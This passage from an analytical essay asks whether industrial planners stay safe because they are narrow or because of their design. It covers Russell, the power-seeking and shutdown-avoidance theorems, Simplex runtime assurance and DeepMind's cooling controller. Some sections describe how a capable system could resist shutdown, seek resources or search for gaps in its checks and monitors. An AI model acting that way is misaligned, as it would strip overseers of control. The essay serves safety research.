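| Southwest | Bad use, with aircraft and crews in separate formulations | None |
| IndiGo | Bad use, through a badly chosen aim | Long duty hours, which the airline wanted |

Dantzig's program prescribed vinegar only because the vinegar itself raised the total. Power-seeking involves resources that are useful for getting something else, so this wasn't power-seeking, even though it looks like a grab for resources.

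Trickle flow comes closer, since the plan uses something the modeler meant to lock. If a person did this, we might call it cheating. But the lock means no more to the solver than the halt order did, and the leak gives it neither an extra van nor an advantage in any later decision.

### What a count of zero can prove

Suppose every run of a planner has the same small probability p of power-seeking, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a single case is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that probability to 5%:

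> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no events, the event rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. MISO's five-minute planner runs about 105,000 times a year, so a year with no events would put the rate below about 1 in 35,000 runs.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it cannot rule out a few cases over another period of the same length. At a rate of 1 in 35,000, the same planner would produce about three cases in the following year.

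The runs are not independent either. They share one program and almost the same formulation, and most take place on ordinary days. If a fault could appear only during a grid emergency, a year of runs might include only a handful that test for it. Counting designs instead of runs avoids part of this problem but leaves far fewer trials. Clean records from twenty unrelated planner designs would still be compatible with a fault in up to 14% of such designs.

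More data of the same kind cannot fix the last limitation. The rule gives an upper bound on p, the rate for the observed systems. A language-model agent has its own rate, q, which does not appear in the formula, so no number of planner runs can bound it. Similarly, a million glider flights without an engine fire are no evidence that jets are safe from engine fires, because gliders have no engines. To apply the planners' record to another system, we need a reason beyond the number of runs to think that whatever keeps planners safe is present there too.

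### Would anyone have noticed?

Some kinds of power-seeking would be easy to notice. A power plant burns fuel when it starts up, and its owner charges for it. MISO's market has more than 550 participants with money at stake. Resistance to being stopped would also be noticeable. *A Configuration Based Pumped Storage Hydro Model in MISO Day-Ahead Market* (2020) gives the time limit for the daily run as 1,200 seconds, so a run that kept going would soon delay the results.

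But an expensive software error at the same organization went uncorrected for eight years. In August 2025, MISO disclosed a coding error in the program that calculates how much spare capacity its region needs. The program considered all hours, although MISO's rules call for the peak hour of each day. The law firm Husch Blackwell traces the error to 2017 and reports that MISO estimates its financial impact at $280 million. Utility Dive reports that the correction cut the effective price of summer capacity in the 2025 auction by 56% in the southern part of the region.

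The error was in a calculation that fed the auction, so it was not a planner's choice. But it shows that a program can shift large sums for years in a closely watched market before anyone corrects the error. Not everyone agreed that it had done harm; RTO Insider's *MISO IMM* reports that MISO's independent market monitor called the resulting prices efficient.

Investigators also tend to record what their job requires them to look for. The Department of Transportation enforces consumer law, so its published findings on Southwest concern refunds, notifications and phone queues. If a planner had obtained extra servers because of a badly set parameter, investigators would probably have recorded a configuration error. A fleet that grew by one unnecessary van at a time might look like ordinary expansion.

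Saying that no incidents are known is therefore a weaker claim than saying that none occurred. For planners like ORION, the formulation is better evidence, and engineers can read it. It includes no option to buy a server, so they can conclude, even without complete incident reports, that ORION never chose to buy one.

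## Why might narrow capability be the whole explanation?

If narrowness is the whole explanation, ORION is safe only because its formulation, which engineers can read, represents too little of the world for any of its plans to involve seeking power. Russell's criticism of fixed objectives supports this view, because he thinks such objectives work only in machines that can affect very little.

### Russell's special case

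AI shares the fixed-objective method with operations research and control theory. Russell calls this method the standard model. He counts route-finding and transportation scheduling among its successes but still considers it a mistake.

People cannot write down everything they want, so a machine's fixed objective is usually incomplete. A more competent machine can push that objective further at the expense of whatever people left out. It also has more reason to act early against anything that might interfere, including its operators. Russell thinks a highly competent machine with an imperfectly specified objective would be enough for a catastrophe, even if the machine never developed goals of its own.

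He would instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior. Such a machine has some reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it is doing something they don't want. A fixed objective is then a special case, suitable only when people can specify everything relevant within the machine's scope of action.

ORION roughly fits the special case. It controls the order of one driver's stops, which affects few enough things that road tests could reveal what UPS had left out. A machine that ran the whole company would affect far more things, and nobody could list them all in advance.

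However, Russell's condition concerns what a machine can affect, not what it knows. A defender of the design explanation could accept the condition and keep the machine's menu of actions short. Russell's condition supports the narrowness explanation only if a more capable system can affect more even with the same menu, which is plausible. For example, a route planner that understood people could choose, from the usual orders of stops, one that would make a supervisor late for a meeting about replacing the planner. But Drexler argues that a bounded task would give it no reason to do so.

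### AlphaGo and self-driving cars

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world Go champion Ke Jie in 2017, is a useful case because its search was so strong. Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner but says it lacks strategic awareness, since its world model covers only the Go board.

He reaches a similar verdict on self-driving cars, though he says he has not investigated them. As he understands it, some combine two kinds of planning. One finds a long route, as a map app does, using a fairly sparse model of the world. The other predicts what nearby road users will do in the next few moments. Neither could predict what would happen if the car had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

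AlphaGo shows that a system can search better than any human without seeking power, which counts against the idea that strong search is dangerous by itself. This fits the narrowness explanation, but it fits the design explanation equally well, because AlphaGo could choose only legal moves and its objective ended with the game. Carlsmith identifies something that power-seeking requires and these systems lack, but we can't tell from his verdicts what the systems would do if they had it.

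### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical counterpart to Russell's worry about incomplete objectives. It describes the state of the world by a list of attributes that people value. People's utility, U, rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designers can put only some of the attributes into the machine's objective, which the machine then maximizes.

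Their example is a system that recommends content to a website's users. The example has four attributes, but two are enough to show the effect. Let r be advertising revenue and w the community's well-being, where neither can fall below zero. People care about r + w, but the system's objective includes only r. Because users have limited attention, r² + w² ≤ 100.

| | Revenue (r) | Well-being (w) | What people care about (r + w) |
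|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Best for people | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| Further optimization | 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| Highest objective | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The machine does a little good at first, because the website began with slightly too little revenue. It then keeps raising revenue past the point that is best for people, because its objective doesn't include their well-being, and leaves them worse off than when it started.

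In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the optimization would not have settled.

In the table, the loss stops at 4 because well-being cannot go below zero. Their second theorem gives the conditions for a loss of any size:

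Suppose that, for every level u, the feasible states with U ≥ u form a closed and bounded set. Then optimizing any objective that leaves out some attributes eventually brings U down to any given level or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition means, loosely, that a world pushed too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The theorem also assumes that utility and resource use vary continuously and rise with every attribute, and it assumes a fixed objective that rises with each attribute it includes. The theorem holds for any optimization method that pushes the objective to its limit.

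If a planner doesn't change any of the things people care about that its objective omits, and the objective values the rest as people do, then any gain in the objective is a real gain. ORION has no influence over a town's water supply, so leaving water out of its objective does no harm. But it does affect how predictable a driver's day is, and leaving that out made its first routes unusable.

The other solution is for people to keep revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. They add that the machine must not hinder the revisions. UPS revised ORION's objective for months, and ORION could not have hindered this, because nothing in its formulation represents a revision. ORION's safety therefore depends partly on its narrowness, which left people able to correct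 its objective.

The theorem therefore supports Russell's claim that incomplete objectives become harmful under strong optimization. But the harm it describes is a side effect, like the overstretched rosters at IndiGo. The machine in the theorem never acquires resources for later use or resists anyone, so we need other results to explain that behavior.

### The power-seeking theorems

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) imagine a universe divided into regions. An agent has a utility function for each region and chooses the plan with the highest total utility. It can use resources in a region and sometimes gets more back than it used. They call a plan that does this a "cheap lunch".

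Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning that nothing there changes its utility. By the first theorem, if a "cheap lunch" is available there and is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. By the second, stronger theorem, every best plan does so if those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. The third theorem extends this result to a region the agent cares about, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

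A universe made of bits illustrates the theorems. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which ruins the bit but yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two regions of three bits each, and the agent cares about only one, which contains 000. If it leaves the other region alone, it can only burn one of its own bits to flip another, for a score of 1. If it burns all three bits in the other region, it can flip all three of its own and score 3. It burns those bits only for their energy, since its goal places no value on destroying them.

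Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what most goals would lead an agent to do. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. They define the power of a state s as the average success an agent could have from there across many possible reward functions R:

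> power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

V(s, R) is the highest total reward an agent can collect starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front rescales the total to a reward per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and a state where the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

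Turner and colleagues get their main results from a kind of counting. Suppose an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and can end up permanently in any of three states, one of which is shutdown. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so avoiding it is best in the other four. With a thousand possible end states, shutdown would be best in one in a thousand assignments. They prove that the same pattern holds in many environments where shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including those that look nothing like the game's real score.

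"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that its theorems cover optimal behavior in finite environments, while real systems are rarely optimal. It also notes that designers try to choose good rewards instead of picking them at random. And it does not claim to show when an agent that seeks power in the paper's sense would take power away from others.

### What survives Thorstad's objections

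Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these theorems give little direct support to the fear that AI will disempower humanity. One of his objections is that the theorems are about keeping options open, which is not the same as taking control of the world.

He also objects that the theorems leave out the designers. In the universe of bits, the designers decide how much the agent values the region where humans live, and if they make that value high, the agent will move resources into the region. Arguments that count reward functions have the same weakness. Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts would make helping her a mistake, but we still don't expect a fairly decent person to hurt her.

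His most inventive objection replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and there are two other end states, the counting argument favors Dreamland in 98 cases out of 100. If the agent would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to stop it. A sophisticated agent might instead avoid Dreamland because it sees that being there is much the same as shutdown, but then the number of states isn't a good guide to what the agent will do.

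Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe a wise fool, an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. Planners show that a machine can be both brilliant and foolish. Dantzig's diet program, for example, solved its problem correctly and prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. But planners are foolish about people because they have no information about them, and a machine able to disempower humanity would need a great deal. It might then also understand people's objections, though it might still give them no weight.

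These objections seem to succeed if the theorems are read as forecasts, because we cannot predict what a carefully designed system will do from the number of reward functions that would make it misbehave. But a conditional claim still holds. If an agent can obtain resources that help its objective more than getting them hurts it, and nothing in the objective counts against taking them, its best plan will include taking them. Thorstad finds this claim plausible but hardly new.

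Tarsney (2025), replying partly to Thorstad in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends slightly more of the idea that power helps with most goals. He drops the assumption of rewards for each state and allows an agent to have any preferences over final outcomes. He concludes that the idea has some truth but often predicts little, because many options cannot be ranked by power until we know what the agent wants. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let the agent bring about almost any outcome it preferred, but no industrial planner has that option.

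### A formulation with no off switch

Turner and colleagues wrote their theorems about agents that learn from rewards, but a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the results to many other systems whose choices change with the goal they are given. It covers any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. A solver fits this description, because new cost figures lead it to a new plan. Whether a solver would tend to seek power then depends on which outcomes its formulation contains.

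In the simplest version of the depot example, the solver could only divide parcels between the depot's vans and a courier. It had no resources to acquire, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares's second theorem did not apply. Every plan also ran for the full five days, so there was no shutdown to avoid. The theorems are correct, but they imply nothing alarming about such a solver. When the modeler added the option to lease a van that would pay for itself, the solver leased it, as the surviving conditional claim implies.

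A milder form of power-seeking can appear even in a closed formulation. If a planner for electric vans models an empty battery as a state from which no more deliveries are possible, most delivery objectives will favor routes that avoid it. Avoiding that state is power-seeking in Turner and colleagues' sense because it keeps options open, but it is also what the operator wants.

Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states that gaining power greatly widens the range of real-world results an agent can produce, a premise that links the mathematics of power-seeking to the fear of it. Although the premise is true of the world, it is true of a planner's problem formulation only if someone includes those extra outcomes.

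It is hard to say whether design or narrowness explains the planner's safety. It could be design, because the modeler left out the off switch, or narrowness, because the solver could not have discovered the switch itself. The difference would matter for a system that learns its world model from data, since it could come to represent servers, budgets and off switches without anyone adding them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave room for the design explanation. They mention, as one possible aim for AI research, powerful tools with so little autonomy and such a limited domain of action that these dangers never arise.

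### What the explanation predicts

In the weak version of the narrowness explanation, narrowness is enough to keep today's planners safe, whatever else their designers did. The strong version adds that their design would not keep them safe without it. Only the strong version makes narrowness the whole explanation, and it makes the risky prediction that a planner should become unsafe if its world model broadens while its objective and menu stay the same. Carlsmith's questions about computing power and being turned off suggest roughly where to look for unsafe behavior.

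The planners' record cannot test this prediction. Let D be the hypothesis that planners with broad world models would seek power despite their bounded design, and suppose someone gives it a probability of 20%. If narrowness is enough to keep existing planners safe, a clean record is certain whether D is true or false. Bayes' rule then gives

> P(D | clean record) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

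Anyone who accepts even the weak version of the narrowness argument cannot cite decades of safe routing and scheduling as a reason to trust advanced systems, because that record does not change the probability that advanced systems are safe.

The same calculation also rules out the opposite inference, that planners would be dangerous if they knew more. That inference depends on their limited knowledge being the only thing that makes them safe, which assumes D. Limited knowledge could be enough to make planners safe whether or not they would be dangerous if they knew more.

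Russell's argument and the theorems give reasons to take D seriously, but they do not establish it, because they barely cover systems that know a lot but can choose only from a short list of options. Evidence would have to come from systems with broader world models and the same restraints. If those systems behaved well, narrowness would not be the whole explanation.

### Must capable systems be goal-directed?

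The prediction of trouble also assumes that a more capable system would pursue its goals in a dangerous way. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts this and points out that "goal-directed" has several meanings. The dangerous one is utility maximization, which means always doing whatever best serves a single measure of success. For many such measures, the system would have reason to seek control of nearly everything.

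A system can reliably bring about a result without being a maximizer. Grace imagines a machine that keeps a house tidy by following a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy the house or tend to improve itself. She calls such systems weak pseudo-agents. She expects buyers to prefer them to full maximizers if maximizers tend to cause damage, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means.

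Industrial planners support part of Grace's case. Within its formulation, a solver comes closer to pure maximization than any human does, since it ranks every plan by one number and can prove that it has found the best. Yet it never searches outside that formulation for other ways to reach its objective. A system can therefore maximize consistently without searching for new kinds of action, and the danger she describes requires both.

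One reply is that people will want systems that search more widely. Carlsmith grants that many tasks may not need agentic planning or strategic awareness, and that specialized systems may do much of the work. But he thinks both properties are useful for many tasks people want to automate, and that building them in may be the most efficient way to get good performance. His argument also doesn't require utility maximization, because power could be useful to a system that plans using a good enough picture of the world, even if it doesn't rank all its options consistently.

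Tarsney likewise expects people to choose to build more agentic systems, because a system that carries out complex plans on its own can replace human labor. He points to language models that take an objective in ordinary language, make a plan, carry it out and adjust it as results come in. Such agents are now in everyday use, which shows that buyers want goal-directed systems, but not how persistently those systems will look for unintended routes to their objectives.

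## Why might the design deserve the credit?

A system can pursue its objective hard without looking for unintended routes if the objective gives those routes no value or penalizes them. Drexler bases his case for the design explanation on this point. He expects stronger optimization to make a system safer when its objective is bounded in space, time and scope and penalizes resource use and side effects. He observes that people usually treat "optimization power" as a source of danger, but that they tend to picture an open-ended objective with few limits on resources.

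### How stronger optimization could reduce risk

Part of the argument is that effects outside the bounds of the objective add nothing to a plan's score, so the search does not favor plans that cause them. Those effects may still happen, but only by accident. The objective can also penalize unwanted effects closer to the task, and a stronger search should then find plans that cause fewer of them.

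Drexler claims only that this will tend to happen, and a small example shows why he is right to hedge. Suppose the depot's planner minimizes

> total = delivery cost + $2 × number of van trips past a school

With a $2 charge for each van trip past the school, a quick search finds a plan with a delivery cost of $300 and 20 trips, for a total of $340. A longer search finds one with a delivery cost of $210 and 35 trips, for a total of $280. The number of trips has risen, but because neither term can be negative, it can never exceed half the total. That limit has fallen from 170 trips to 140. In general, if each unit of a side effect adds λ to the total, a plan with total T can cause at most T/λ units. Stronger search lowers this limit, although the side effect itself sometimes increases.

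An objective does not penalize an effect it leaves out, so it sets no limit on that effect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers this case, so it does not contradict Drexler, but it shows how much his argument depends on someone having listed the side effects that matter.

Developers also optimize the system itself, and Drexler thinks this removes abilities that the task doesn't need. He argues that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because that ability would use memory and computing time without improving any translation. Developers can also shape what the system is able to do by penalizing its use of computing more heavily than the computing actually costs them. Since devising a harmful scheme takes computation, a high enough penalty might prevent even schemes that nobody had thought of.

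This part of the argument is weaker, because it assumes that off-task abilities are expensive. Carlsmith describes a pressure toward generality. Developers gave GPT-3, an early large language model, fairly general abilities by training it to predict text, and then tuned it for particular tasks such as coding. When a task offers too little data for direct training, general training may be the only practical route. If one general system costs less to build than a hundred specialists, developers trying to cut costs will keep the extra abilities. Drexler's translation example is less convincing now, because the language models people use for translation can also plan a road trip.

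His point about plans doesn't have this problem. It concerns what the objective rewards, so it could hold for a system with many abilities it has no use for.

### Five common safeguards

Planning systems usually combine several restraints, though few have all of these:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action menu | Actions that no variable represents, such as buying a server | Harmful combinations of permitted actions |
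| Bounded objective | Acquisitions that pay off only later or elsewhere | Side effects that the objective leaves out |
| No memory between runs | Schemes that one run begins and another finishes | Lasting effects in the world, such as a year-long lease |
| Human review of plans | Visible mistakes, such as 500 gallons of vinegar | Mistakes that look reasonable |
| Separate protective system | Dangerous states, whatever plan led to them | Dangers that the protective system cannot measure |

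Keeping runs separate is easier for software than for people. A person learns by doing a job, but a computer's memory, Drexler points out, allows a clean separation between performing a task and learning from it. Carlsmith likewise expects a system's abilities to be easier to control if the numbers that determine its responses, such as a neural network's weights, stay fixed during use.

Unlike the other four, the protective system can work even if no one understands the planner. Engineers have developed this idea furthest in controlling aircraft and other machines.

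### The Simplex architecture

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes the Simplex architecture. The architecture pairs a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple verified controller that takes over when necessary.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting method works, and they also have a much faster program that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a small verified program, which stops it from adding, deleting or altering any item. The verified program then checks that the list is in order, which is far easier than sorting it. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the slow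 method sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that the same is true if a person replaces the fast program.

A flight controller is harder to check, because engineers often cannot tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would produce, and to reject the command if the simple controller might not be able to keep the aircraft stable from there.

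Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, gives the example of a car 3 meters from a wall and moving toward it at 3 meters per second. The car is safe at this instant but will not be a second later. Suppose that 3 meters per second is its top speed, that its brakes slow it by 3 meters per second every second, and that a monitor checks it every half second. The complex controller may continue only if

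> distance to the wall > v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the top speed, t is the time until the next check, and a is the braking rate. The car could cover 1.5 meters before the next check and needs another 1.5 meters to stop, so the simple controller has to start braking once the wall is 3 meters away.

This rule does not refer to the complex controller. Replacing that controller with a far more intelligent one would not change the car's stopping distance, so the car would still not hit the wall. This is the clearest example of the design explanation, because the system remains safe when capability grows but the design does not change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a separation of capability from authority.

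Engineers have used the idea on real machines. Crenshaw describes a prototype that balanced a rod on a moving cart. The cart could still save the rod from any angle and position within an outer envelope, and the complex controller was in charge only within a tighter envelope inside it. Developers could therefore upload untested controllers while the machine was running without worrying that the rod would fall. Sha's main commercial example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant copies remain vulnerable to faults in their shared design, so a second copy of the normal controller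 would offer less protection.

The guarantee has conditions. Sha requires that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs in time, and that it works despite every fault the engineers have planned for. Crenshaw adds that Simplex could not have saved the rod from a faulty sensor. The design also reduces performance somewhat. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that the complex controller gets only as much freedom as engineers can certify. If they can prove recovery from only half of the safe states, the complex controller must stay out of the other half.

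Simplex also needs a danger that sensors can measure and a safe state to return to. Avoiding a wall meets both conditions. Preventing some kinds of power-seeking might too, since a monitor could cap the number of processors a program uses and shut it down if it exceeds the cap. Influence over people is much harder to guard against this way, because no instrument measures it and a simple controller could not easily undo it.

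### DeepMind's cooling controller

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to save energy in Google's data centers. Human operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. Two years later, the companies let a new version control the equipment directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software picks the combination that should use the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. A local control system at the data center then checks the chosen actions before carrying them out.

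Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The software estimates the uncertainty of its predictions and discards actions with low confidence.
- Each chosen action has to pass two checks, one against a list of constraints that the operators wrote and one against the local system's own constraints.
- The cloud software and the data center stay in constant communication.
- A monitor watches continuously for violations of the safety constraints.
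- If the AI violates one, control switches automatically to a neutral state.
- These handovers are smooth, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
- Conventional rules stand ready as a backup.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

Of the system's safeguards, only the uncertainty estimate clearly depends on the neural networks' own predictions. Most of the others would still work if the networks were badly wrong, much as a car's brakes work whatever its complex controller does. Google also limited the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings.

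Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such savings figures are not always comparable. The controller achieved its savings by learning to exploit winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which surprised the operators.

This makes the controller a better test of the design explanation than ORION is. Engineers can read ORION's formulation, but nobody could read the controller's neural networks in the same way. The controller found a method that experts had not expected, and Gamble and Gao report that it operated safely. The test is still limited, because the networks' inputs described the cooling system and not the people who ran it.

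Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give more detail about a similar algorithm, which they tried on a university campus and in a building with shops and apartments. Every five minutes it generated about 100,000 candidate actions, each consisting of 12 settings. The engineers imposed 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on later sensor readings, such as temperatures. The software never considered an action that broke one of the 59. For the other 24 it had to rely on predictions from several separately trained networks, and it kept an action only if

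> μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ measures how much the networks disagree, u is the limit and α sets how cautious to be. Suppose the limit is 60 degrees and α is 2. An action with an average prediction of 58 degrees passes if σ is 1 degree, since 58 + 2 = 60, but fails if σ is 1.5.

Constraints on actions offer more safety than constraints on results, because the system can enforce a limit on its actions but relies on predictions to control their results. Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that constraints on results would be met. Their system met them about as often as the conventional controller it replaced, which also broke some of them.

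Google's own controller may not have used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes it because it may have been a form of predictive control. Either way, it counts as an industrial planner.

Neither cooling system had all five safeguards in the table. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day on everything it had recorded, so what it learned carried over between days. Google gave up routine human review because operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked for automation, not because anyone had found review unnecessary for safety. This suggests that human review may be the first safeguard to be dropped when a planner works well.

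### Narrowness as a design decision

The narrowness of these cooling systems was partly deliberate. Luo and colleagues used their knowledge of cooling equipment to choose 50 measurements as inputs. They also chose not to have the system control the order in which the chillers switch on and off, because that would have required predictions several weeks ahead.

Carlsmith discusses both kinds of restriction as ways to make advanced AI safer. He argues that a specialist in one kind of research could be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general system, and much less dangerous. Specialists can also be better at their jobs, just as the best separate flashlights and cameras are better than the ones in a phone.

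Most people carry a phone rather than a separate device for each task, and Carlsmith expects similar pressures to favor general systems in AI. A general system adapts more easily when a factory changes its product, and one assistant is easier to deal with than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. A well-coordinated group of specialized systems might also behave like a single general one. And specialization doesn't make a system safe if the specialty is dangerous, as hacking would be.

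His other proposal is to give systems short-term objectives, which he calls myopia. Acquiring resources or deceiving people often costs something now and pays off later, so a system with a short horizon has less reason to do either. The depot's van lease is an innocent case of the same calculation. Leasing the van costs $200 and saves $60 a day in courier fees. A solver that looks three days ahead counts savings of $180 and doesn't lease, while one that looks four days ahead counts $240 and does. An acquisition is worthwhile when

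> daily benefit × days in the horizon > cost

A short horizon therefore excludes acquisitions that pay off slowly, but the safe length depends on how much the system can do with what it acquires. If better routing raised the van's savings to $110 a day, a two-day horizon would be long enough to justify the lease. Carlsmith makes this point about AI generally and warns that an extremely capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

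He also doubts that people will settle for short horizons, because they will want AI to run factories and companies over years. Training AI on tasks with many steps could also give it longer-term objectives than the developers intended.

### Did anyone build these features to prevent power-seeking?

It may seem odd to credit a design with preventing something its designers apparently never considered. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers safely and to update systems while they were running. Luo and colleagues gave their controller a fixed planning horizon partly because building managers found it easier to understand than the usual alternative of discounting later savings.

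However, a feature can prevent harm even if nobody intended it to. A hedge that a farmer plants as a windbreak also keeps the cattle in. Whether a feature deserves credit depends on what would happen without it, not on the designer's reasons. The depot's formulation had no option to ignore the halt, so the solver could not ignore it, whether the modeler had omitted the option for safety or had never thought of it.

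The objection does reveal a practical weakness, since people take better care of a safeguard if they know it is one. An engineer who thinks of a short horizon as a convenience for building managers might lengthen it to save a little energy, without a safety review. Google planned to widen its controller's operating range as the technology matured, which may be reasonable for cooling but would be dangerous if one of those limits were also preventing a problem that nobody was watching for.

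### Safeguards without an opponent

No industrial planner is known to have tried to get around its safeguards from the outside, so we can't tell from the planners' record how well those safeguards would hold against a system that did. Carlsmith compares AI to a contractor called Bob, whom he can hire safely without sharing Bob's values, partly because he doesn't give Bob access to the company's bank account. But if Bob were good enough at hacking, he might get access anyway.

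Checks that work well against accidents can fail against a search. Suppose a controller's actions have to pass two independent checks, and each check misses one bad action in a thousand. Both miss the same action one time in a million. If the controller proposes one bad action a day by accident, one will get through about every 2,700 years. Now suppose that every five minutes the controller generates 100,000 bad actions and can tell which of them would pass. The chance that at least one passes is

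> 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

With 288 five-minute cycles in a day, a bad action would pass the checks about 27 times a day. The checks are no worse than before, but the controller now favors actions that they wrongly approve.

Part of the reply is that solvers have already searched hard for gaps in the limits inside a formulation. Dantzig's program found the error in his vinegar data, and trickle flow exploits a rounding margin of 0.00001. Solvers find such gaps without intent, and modelers have had decades to learn which kinds of rule hold. But no solver has searched for gaps outside its formulation, such as in the operating system or in the attention of whoever reviews its plans.

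Some safeguards also rest on proof, so their reliability doesn't depend on which opponents they have faced. Sha's sorting system gives the right answer even if the fast program is trying to give a wrong one. The proof assumes that the fast program cannot tamper with the checker. To reduce that kind of risk, Nesti and colleagues treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition and run them in a separate virtual machine, apart from the software that handles safety. Jäger and colleagues report that their version of Simplex stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. But a capable opponent might time its actions to do the most damage, which an injected fault does not do.

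The objection is therefore strongest against human review and ordinary software barriers, which could get weaker as the system gets smarter. It is weak against leaving an option off the menu, as long as the system can affect the world only through that menu.

### Unforeseen combinations

A menu of harmless actions can still allow a harmful plan. Shutting down one of two cooling towers for maintenance is routine, but shutting down both could overheat the building. Whoever writes the menu has to anticipate this, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. If each of the 12 settings in Luo and colleagues' system had only ten possible values, there would be a trillion combinations at every step.

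Luo and colleagues found that a building manager could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but that listing every rule in advance was very hard. Some rules also conflicted, leaving no permitted action. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) raises a further problem, about sequences of actions in self-driving vehicles. Existing safety checks mostly concern immediate dangers such as collisions, so a command can pass them all and still leave the vehicle unable to finish its mission, for example by using up too much of the remaining budget.

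However, an author doesn't have to foresee every combination if some fact holds for all of them. For example, every route on ORION's menu is an order of stops. Sha's method instead lets the complex controller try any combination of commands and steps in only when the resulting state would be too close to danger. Engineers then need a description of the dangerous states, which is usually much shorter than a list of all the ways to reach them.

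Some additions to a menu would make both methods fail. If one entry were "run this program", and the program could be anything, a plan could include almost anything a computer can do, and no useful fact would hold for all plans. A menu's safety therefore depends less on how many entries it has than on how much each entry allows a plan to do.

Drexler concedes that combinations of stable, well-understood components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways. He expects developers to notice which arrangements cause trouble and avoid them, and he thinks this will be easier than confining an AI that rewrites itself. He may be right that it is easier, but developers can learn this way only if they can see the trouble and survive the early cases. Google's operators did not foresee the colder water, but that surprise was harmless and involved a temperature their sensors already measured.

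## What happens when search strength, the formulation or the setting changes one at a time?

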